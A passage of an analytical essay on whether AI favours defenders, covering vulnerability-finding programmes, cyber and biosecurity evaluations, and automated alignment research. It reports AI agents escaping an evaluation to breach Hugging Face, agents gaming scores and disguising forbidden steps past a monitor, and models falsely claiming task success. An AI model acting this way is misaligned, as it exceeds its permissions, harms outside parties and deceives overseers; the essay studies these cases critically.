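The vendors Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would "burn out and give up". A shorter deadline makes sense if somebody else will soon find the flaw anyway, and Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery. But the deadline doesn't produce the patch, so its success depends on whether maintainers can work faster.

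### What Glasswing and Daybreak gave defenders

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased frontier model that it said could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. By late May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, mostly in their own products, that they or the model rated high or critical. The programme later added about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

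Anthropic also scanned *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
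| Patched | 629 |

Not every row is a subset of the one above it, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the outside check. Fewer than a third of the flaws that the firms confirmed had reached maintainers. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace.

About 12 percent of the reported flaws have been patched, which is a poor rate for a programme meant to protect people. This is partly because Anthropic's public ledger of flaws reported or about to be reported grew from 2,736 findings in early September to 7,349 in early November, so many maintainers had probably had only a few weeks to respond. Maintainers are also short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

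Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger. That count is almost certainly too low, since Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. His evidence on the quality of the findings is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves validation to maintainers, and confirmed only six, all of low severity. In an earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Anthropic's headline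 totals for severe flaws therefore need a large discount where only the model has rated them.

Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This doesn't follow, because attackers exploit very few published flaws of any kind, and they would also exploit few if a programme found the flaws before they did.

The results look much better when the owners of the code fix the flaws themselves. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Businesses using a Claude tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

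OpenAI's Daybreak programme, launched in May 2026, combines models trained for security work with a scanning tool and restricts the strongest versions to approved defenders. In June OpenAI reported that the tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March and that human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. That is more than 100 times Anthropic's open-source total, but the two numbers measure different things. Daybreak's users were working through findings in code they had chosen to scan, and OpenAI's figure includes no outside check of how many findings were real security flaws. Organisations that used Daybreak to fix serious flaws are still safer as a result.

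Both programmes establish premise (1) for cybersecurity. They provide only half the evidence needed for premise (2), because they count the flaws fixed but do not measure what attackers did with similar tools.

### The same skill in attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look at the network to full control of it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. OpenAI later reported 7 of 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

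With ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. The 95% intervals are about 7 to 65 percent and 26 to 88 percent. The change from no model finishing to several finishing within months is much harder to dismiss. AISI also cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could take over a well-guarded company.

Anthropic's May update on Glasswing cites AISI's tests as evidence of how much Mythos Preview can help defenders. This is reasonable, since a model that can carry out an attack can show a company where it is vulnerable. But it also means the same test score supports both running the programme and keeping the model from the public.

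OpenAI faced the same problem in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the top level in its rules on severe risks. It released the model but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, so a small hospital's security team outside the group loses help it could have used. OpenAI evidently judged that general access would do more harm.

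Restrictions like this help only until other developers catch up. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, matter most because their makers cannot take them back or control who uses them. In its July trends report, AISI found that the best of them, released in June, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed Anthropic model from February. That four-month lead is only slightly longer than the old 90-day disclosure window. In August the Chinese developer Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 had beaten leading American models at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai ran those tests itself and gave access only to selected security partners, but no American company controls what it does with the model.

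Records of real attacks give a rough idea of the harm so far. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about 70 percent in the monthly rate. Google thinks most of the growth came from n-days (flaws that were already public), possibly because attackers used AI to analyse patches. An AI research agent discovered one flaw that attackers exploited within four days of its disclosure.

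These figures don't show that AI has made things worse overall. The monthly number of disclosed flaws also doubled during 2026, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the year's total. Google calls the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The count also weights each flaw equally, whether it hurt one company or a thousand. Most importantly, nobody knows how many attacks there would have been in 2026 if neither attackers nor defenders had used AI. Without that baseline, premise (2) remains undecided for cybersecurity.

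### The Hugging Face breach

Testing AI for dangerous capabilities can cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation in which many AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, worked in an environment it believed was isolated. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

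METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

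The breach is a harm caused by safety testing, and an honest estimate of AI's net effect on cyber defence would include it. It is also evidence about the safety of AI that a less realistic test might have missed, since agents that break out of an evaluation might also break out of a customer's network. If developers abandoned such tests, they would release capable models without knowing what those models can do. A better response is to treat the test as a hazardous operation, with verified containment and monitoring that would catch a breach before the victim does.

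### DNA orders and laboratory novices

Biologists use AI to design proteins, some of which may become medicines. The same software can redesign a harmful protein. Companies that make DNA to order therefore compare each order with known dangerous sequences.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this screening could catch AI designs. They used openly available software to produce altered versions of proteins of concern, entirely on computers, and ran them through several screening tools, which missed many of them. Before publishing, the team worked with the tools' makers on patches, much as researchers do with a software flaw. The patched tools caught about 97 percent of the designs judged most likely to work. The remaining 3 percent matter because a determined person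 could keep trying.

This is a better result for defenders than most of the Glasswing figures because fewer people had to act. A patch for a popular program protects only the users who install it, and there may be millions of them, while an update to a few screening tools protects every DNA company that uses them at once. But screening can only stop orders placed with companies that do it, and the study doesn't show which of the missed designs would have been harmful.

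An AI chatbot might also help an unskilled person do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, one using chatbots and the internet and the other using only the internet. The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did in the chatbot group and 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) did in the internet-only group.

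The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence against a smaller effect. So few participants succeeded that the 95% interval runs from chatbot users being about a fifth as likely to succeed as the control group to nearly three times as likely. Chatbot users did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated a typical improvement of about 1.4 times, with an interval that includes no effect. Newer models could help more, and a trained biologist might get more out of any model than a novice.

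The trial also illustrates dual use. A chatbot that can't teach a would-be attacker to handle cells can't teach a student to do it either. If a later trial finds that chatbots are excellent laboratory tutors, that ability will be useful in science education and a concern for biosecurity.

### Who gains in the long run

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe ask what happens when both sides in a conflict get more resources in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argue that extra resources sometimes favour attackers at first and defenders later, as in the search for software flaws.

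A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that a program contains 100 flaws, that attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, and that their searches are independent. Defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find before anyone can exploit them. The number left for attackers to use is

100 × p × (1 − p × f)

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | All found flaws fixed in time (f = 1) | 80% fixed in time | 40% fixed in time |
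|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 60 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools on both sides help attackers at first but eventually leave them with no flaws to exploit. If defenders fix half or less in time, every improvement in the tools helps attackers. The calculation leaves out some of defenders' advantages, such as earlier access to the best models, and the fact that attackers don't try to use every flaw. Still, it suggests that how quickly defenders fix flaws matters at least as much as how well models find them.

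The best argument for the defenders is that a program has a finite number of flaws, and a fixed flaw stays fixed. The owner can search the code repeatedly before release, when an attacker usually has nothing to attack. Models can also help write the patches, so f should rise along with p. Mozilla's results and the 2,100 patches in three weeks suggest that this is already happening where owners control their code. Developers might eventually write important programs with mathematical proofs that whole classes of flaw are absent, so even an attacker with a very capable model would find no flaws of those kinds to exploit. Anthropic expects important code to become much harder to attack, but warns of a risky period first.

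However, there is no practical limit to the number of software flaws, because people keep writing software and AI lets them write more of it. Google's researchers counted over 1,500 flaws disclosed in AI-related software alone in 2026. Many devices never get updates, including old hospital machines considered too risky to switch off. Attackers can also deceive employees instead of exploiting code. Even if defence eventually wins, an attack in the meantime could do irreversible damage.

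Biology makes the pessimistic case stronger. Defenders can patch a screening tool in days, but protecting people from a new disease takes much longer, because a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and accepted while the disease spreads. The optimistic case relies on fixing weaknesses before an attack, which in biology mostly means restricting access to dangerous materials, detecting outbreaks early and making it harder for infections to spread in buildings.

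The argument that AI favours defence is probably right for large, well-funded software companies, and it may become right for most software if AI can take over checking and patching. It is much less convincing for neglected software, and least convincing for biology. A single verdict would hide these differences.

### Differential development and d/acc

If a technology could help either side, a government or a company can try to influence which uses arrive first. *Differential development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed a version of the idea that included slowing dangerous technologies. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, added that the order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them eventually arrive. For example, a vaccine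 that exists before an outbreak does much more good than the same vaccine two years later.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a popular form in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, but also for decentralised and democratic. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology but thinks people should choose its direction. He favours tools that make attack harder without giving anyone central control, such as better air filtering, early detection of disease, secure software, and systems that help people judge what is true online.

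A use of AI fits this strategy best if it helps attackers little. Delivering software updates faster is a good example, because attackers gain nothing when other people's computers are updated sooner. Screening DNA orders, rewriting old code in safer forms and monitoring sewage for new diseases also qualify. In the earlier calculation, these uses raise f without raising the attackers' p.

The strategy becomes difficult when a protective tool needs the dangerous skill. A company can't train a model to find software flaws only for defenders. It can give defenders the model first, as Glasswing and Daybreak do, but that works only if they have enough time to finish patching. If a rival publishes a comparable open-weight model four months later, attackers can use it to find the flaws that are still unpatched. Even a patch can help attackers if users are slow to install it. Calling work defensive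 also attracts money, and a developer could describe almost any improvement in a general-purpose model that way. The same difficulty arises for AI used in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

Defences might also come too late, because air filters and secure software take years to build and install, and dangerous AI abilities might arrive sooner. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considers what to do if defensive technology is too slow. His options include legal liability for AI and, as a last resort, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. d/acc does not settle the wider dispute about the pace of AI development in favour of speed, since its best-known advocate wants a way to slow down if defence falls behind.

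## Using AI to make AI itself safer

AI can also help reduce the dangers it creates. Most work on this is alignment research, and researchers hope AI models can take over much of it.

The baseline matters even more here than in a hospital. Women would get breast cancer even if nobody had invented AI that reads mammograms, but frontier models can deceive their users only because companies build them. A tool that makes these models more honest prevents no harm compared with a world without them, though it could prevent a great deal compared with a world in which companies build them anyway. People who favour using AI for alignment research mostly assume that companies will keep building frontier models.

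### Three security factors and two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, made a detailed case for using AI to make AI safer in a series of essays that he began in 2025. One of them, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, starts from two quantities. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or released so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range.

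Three abilities, which Carlsmith calls *security factors*, make this possible. *Safety progress* extends the range, for example through better training methods. *Risk evaluation* tracks the frontier and the edge of the range, and forecasts where the next model will fall. *Capability restraint* is the ability to slow down or stop before crossing the edge. Carlsmith compares AI developers to explorers in a dark cave where toxic slime coats some surfaces. They need a lamp that melts the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control to stand still until it has melted.

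His argument for using AI then runs roughly as follows:

1. Making extremely capable AI safe could take a huge amount of difficult research.
2. Human alignment researchers are few, and they work slowly compared with AI models.
3. Capable models will speed up the development of even more capable ones, which Carlsmith calls the *AI capabilities feedback loop*.
4. If safety research still depends on human labour by then, the frontier will probably leave the safety range unless developers slow down a lot.
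5. Long worldwide slowdowns are hard to achieve.

Carlsmith concludes that people should try very hard to use AI labour to strengthen all three factors. This could start an *AI safety feedback loop*, in which safe access to capable models makes people better at handling the next, more capable ones.

The plan needs a period in which models are good enough to do useful safety research but can't yet cause a catastrophe, given the precautions around them. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot". He thinks it probably exists, because any AI capable of escaping human control should also be capable of alignment research on par with the best human experts. That is a decent reason to expect useful models to arrive no later than uncontrollable ones, but it doesn't show how long the period would last, and three weeks would be of little use.

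### From Superalignment to automated researchers

OpenAI announced a similar plan in July 2023, in a post titled *Introducing Superalignment*. A new team led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

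Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share. The team didn't last long enough to test the idea properly, but its history is a reason to doubt plans that depend on a company reserving resources years in advance for safety.

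Anthropic has since run the kind of research that OpenAI had in mind. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August with a broader experiment. Agents worked on ten known faults of language models, including deception, leaking private information, seeking power, and *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong.

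For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. The agents could see each other's results but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to train the small model to copy a stronger model's behaviour.

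The score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 90 out of 100, it closes 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five such tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is zero if any test shows no improvement.

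The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This suggests that people who choose the tests still do an essential part of the research.

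### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best method was also the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, and the top result among that many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

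The scoring probably also exaggerated Claude's advantage over people. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, but an idea could score zero because just one of several tests failed to improve. A researcher who could see that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Anthropic's chart for deception shows that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average of six proposals. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

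The agents' practical advantage is that they cost less than human researchers. At the rates Chen and colleagues report, five agents working for the full 48 hours use about $960 of model time, not counting the hardware for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. Even if human ideas are just as good, a laboratory can afford to try far more ideas from agents.

The later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), makes a more careful claim. Its title drops "reliably" and specifies the kind of failure. The new title describes the result fairly, since the experiment covers faults that people already know how to measure.

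A smaller experiment came closer to Carlsmith's safety loop. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent after full training. The result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the final score. Opus 4.8 was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to 156 on a broad index of capabilities, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a model could align a much stronger successor.

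### Research that experiments cannot settle

Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, but much alignment research has none. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research aims to raise a score. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting its mistakes. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements often last for centuries. Alignment involves all three kinds. Reducing how often a model flatters its users is a matter of improving a score, and finding out why it flatters them is ordinary science. Whether a hundred such results make it safe to release the most capable model yet is largely a conceptual question.

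Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic, because he thinks automated experimenters could improve the ways people check conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the model's help. If some method of questioning the model reliably led the physicists to the right answers, it might also help people judge arguments about alignment. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical papers and see whether AI assistance helps readers find them.

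Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, they argue that AI agents could produce convincing but wrong research even without *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals of their own. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

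In physics, experiments usually expose wrong ideas. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this, because they might discover a mistake only when a company releases a dangerous model that everyone believed was safe.

A lot depends on whether the failures of weak models resemble those of strong ones. If they do, researchers can learn from small accidents, and Carlsmith's plan looks reasonable. If the worst failures appear only in models that can already do great damage, testing weaker models won't reveal them in time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, since their agents can't work on a failure that nobody has built a test for.

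### Using models to check models

In the August experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewing model. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

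The true number of cases may be higher, because the count leaves out any the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not.

Using a model as a checker requires some trust in it, but the amount depends on the task. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A physicist can check the equations in a textbook on string theory, while most other readers have to rely on the authors' reputation. Similarly, a researcher can rerun an agent's experiment without trusting the agent. When the work is too difficult for people to check, they need evidence about the model itself, which a scheming model could distort.

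Adding more safety checks helps less when they share blind spots. Suppose a developer runs three checks on a new model, and each would miss a dangerous one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three would miss it once in 1,000 cases. If all three rely on models with the same blind spot, they could all miss it once in ten. A developer who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even with the correct error rate for each check. Bowkis and colleagues think shared errors are especially likely when AI systems do the research, because copies of a model have the same training and data.

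Errors could also build up if each generation of models helps to certify the next. If each certification has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, and nobody catches errors later, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Human oversight could improve those odds considerably, but only if people can still understand what they are overseeing.

Existing checks miss serious problems. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it added tests for the behaviour.

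### Whether the help comes in time

AI may speed up capability research before it speeds up safety research. Developers can often tell within hours whether a model has become better at coding, so an agent working on coding gets constant feedback. Chen and colleagues could give their agents similar feedback only because each training run took half an hour. They expect some of the more serious failures to appear only when a model works independently for days, which would make every experiment slower and more expensive.

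Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, doubts that safety research will get a convenient moment to catch up. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he argues that by the time AI becomes a superhuman safety researcher, companies will already be using it in many places where it could do great harm. New ideas also take years to spread. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak proposes that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety, rather than rely on a late burst of safety work.

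In reply to the worry about timing, Carlsmith argues that capability researchers also need to judge work that has no simple score. Sycophancy and cheating by AI systems would hinder them too, so companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems. He accepts that this is only partly reassuring. A mistake in capability research may waste a training run, while certifying a dangerous model as safe could do irreversible harm. Useful methods could also come too late, after AI development has sped up.

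In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith argues that automated research doesn't remove the need to slow down, because it matters how much time safety researchers have even if AI does most or all of the work. For example, even ten thousand AI researchers would have to wait for an experiment that takes a month.

He also considers the objection that companies will use "AI for AI safety" as an excuse to build dangerous models. He concedes this could happen but thinks people should judge the idea on its merits and fight the misuse separately. Another objection is that safety work will itself speed up capabilities. He answers that companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers would add relatively little. That seems right for most projects, but it is less convincing for a general method of making AI agents better researchers, which every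 developer could copy.

### Are more capable models safer?

Barak sees some truth in the view that alignment will largely take care of itself as models improve, because he regards safety as one of an AI's capabilities. A model that understands instructions better will misread fewer of them, and customers won't trust an unreliable agent with important work. But he doesn't think markets will adapt fast enough. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut the death rate per distance travelled by a factor of roughly 100. Aviation also has a clear measure of success, a safe landing, which general-purpose AI lacks.

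Total harm can rise even if each new model makes fewer mistakes per task. A model that succeeds in 99 percent of tasks fails ten times in 1,000. If the next model succeeds in 99.9 percent, and people therefore give it 100,000 tasks, it fails 100 times. The new tasks may also be more important.

A model can also perform better without having better intentions. One that understands people well can explain a contract more clearly, but it can also deceive more convincingly. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, therefore propose judging safety research by the balance between safety and general capabilities. Suppose that each 10-point rise in general ability usually brings 4 points on a truthfulness test. If a new training method raises ability by 10 points and truthfulness by 5, only 1 of those 5 points improves the balance, because the other 4 would be expected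 from the rise in ability alone. A method that adds 5 points of truthfulness without adding to general ability is much more valuable for safety, although both methods could be reported as the same 5-point gain.

The idea is useful, but the two quantities are hard to separate in practice. For example, following instructions accurately is both a safety property and something customers pay for. A shift in the balance also doesn't show whether a model is safe enough to release. Differential development, discussed in the section on cybersecurity and biology, applies similar reasoning to whole technologies.

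The evidence so far doesn't show that models reliably become either safer or less safe as they become more capable. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models over time, which fits the optimistic view, but it suspects that updated training caused the improvement. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which companies gave impossible coding tasks to models that were among the most capable of their time. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, which matters for a plan that relies on such teams to do research. Safety can improve alongside capability, but it seems to do so mainly when developers work on it.

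### The climbing argument

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne raise a more radical doubt in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They argue that under certain assumptions safety measures make the eventual disaster worse. Imagine a climber who is certain to fall at some point. Better equipment lets him climb higher before he does, so he falls further. For AI, the argument has three premises:

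1. AI systems will eventually fail, whatever people do.
2. The more powerful a system is when it fails, the more harm it does.
3. Safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

If all three hold, partial safety can be worse than none. Suppose an unsafe system would fail early and do 10 units of harm, while a safer one would fail later and do 100. The safety work would then add 90 units of harm.

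Premise (3) describes something that does happen. Companies release models more widely once they have safeguards, and a small early accident might have made them more cautious. But the premise assumes that poor safety would hold developers back. If they would build the more powerful system anyway, perhaps because of competition, safety measures make an accident less likely without doing much to increase how powerful the systems become.

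Premise (1) is the weakest because the argument needs a large failure to be inevitable, and only small ones certainly are. A constant yearly risk makes disaster nearly certain in the long run. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent over a century. But if safety research halves the risk every year, starting from 1 percent, the total chance never reaches 2 percent. So whether disaster is inevitable depends on how fast the risk falls, and safety research is meant to make it fall.

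The argument keeps some force even if premise (1) is rejected. In the example with 10 and 100 units of harm, safety work that gives a 50 percent chance of avoiding failure still leaves an average of 50 units, five times as much as doing nothing. It would need to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to reduce the expected harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider the hope that safety work will succeed, but think it faces obstacles built into the problem. Their argument is a good warning against safety measures that make a system look ready for a much more dangerous job than it can safely do, but not a good reason to abandon safety research, because the numbers that would justify doing so are guesses.

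### Forecasts, negotiations and inspections

Alignment research is only one way to strengthen Carlsmith's three factors. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, covers a wider range of AI tools. Some, such as AI forecasters, help people understand their situation. Others help people cooperate, for example by negotiating agreements and verifying that everyone keeps to them. A third group, which includes automated alignment research, addresses particular dangers directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can speed up the development of such tools instead of waiting for companies to build them, for example by collecting suitable training data and building good products around existing models.

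Forecasting is a promising place to start because developers can eventually check forecasts against what happened. They can test an AI forecaster on thousands of short-term questions and measure how often events it rated 70 percent likely occurred. Good forecasts of the next model's abilities would improve risk evaluation, though a strong record on elections and inflation is weaker evidence of accuracy on events with no precedent.

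AI could support capability restraint by helping to verify agreements. Two rival countries might each agree to limit the training of powerful models but refuse to let the other's inspectors into their data centres. In principle, an AI inspector could examine a country's records, report only whether the country had broken the agreement, and delete everything else. Both sides would need to trust the inspector, so they would still have to check a model, but the inspector's question is much narrower than whether a new AI is aligned. Carlsmith expects AI work on forecasting, cybersecurity and monitoring computer chips to be easier to evaluate than conceptual alignment research.

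Negotiation tools could help two governments find terms that both prefer to an uncontrolled race. But Carlsmith notes that restraint is an unusually political problem, and that more AI labour won't help much if the main obstacle is a lack of political will. A government that doesn't want an agreement can use the same software to stall or bargain harder, and a company could use a forecasting tool to plan how to overtake its rivals. The tools are most likely to help where people already want to cooperate but can't predict the danger or verify each other's promises.

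## How the point is used against calls for caution

In public debate, hardly anyone lays out the argument against precaution premise by premise. Politicians have a few seconds and columnists a few hundred words, so they state one premise and leave the audience to fill in the rest. Four moves are especially common.

*Changing the subject* means answering a worry about one thing with good news about another, as when somebody asks whether frontier models could shut down hospitals and is told that AI finds tumours. *Pooling* means putting very different systems under the one word "AI", so that the good record of one seems to belong to all. *Counting only benefits* ignores the harms, which also determine the net effect. *Citing the harm of delay* means pointing to the harm that goes unprevented while people hold back a useful technology. This is legitimate, because the harm can be real and cautious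 people sometimes forget it, but it goes wrong when the speaker exaggerates how much delay a proposal would cause.

### Andreessen's manifesto and Vance's speech

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, made an extreme case against delay in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he considers a death a form of murder if somebody stopped an AI that would have prevented it.

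The claim that any delay to AI costs lives, and is therefore a kind of murder, has a serious argument behind it. An official who approves a bad medicine ends up in the newspapers, while one who holds up a good medicine escapes notice because nobody can name the patients who died waiting. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too slow, and somebody should speak for those patients. But the claim is too broad, since two more months of tests on a new chatbot don't keep a single driverless car off the road. And if it is murder to hold back a system that would have saved lives, it can hardly be innocent to release one that takes them, and nobody knows in advance which kind of decision they are making.

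In February 2025 the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He changed the subject openly, which is better than hiding the change, and he added that safety concerns had not been dropped. Choosing to talk about opportunity does not amount to claiming that the risks are small.

Andrew Ng, who teaches AI through his company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the speech in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) and offered an argument to support it. He compares AI to a laptop, which he thinks is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. He prefers to talk about "responsible AI" because he thinks this would speed up the benefits, deal better with real problems and so make people safer. He accepts that some things, such as aeroplanes, can be dangerous because of how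 they were built, even when skilled people use them.

So the dispute is about whether a frontier model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane. The laptop comparison was defensible in early 2025, but it is much harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being asked to. Ng also says that the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park slowed European AI without making anyone safer. He offers no evidence for either claim. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit, and Anthropic now cites the institute's tests of hacking ability.

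### Amodei's call to slow down

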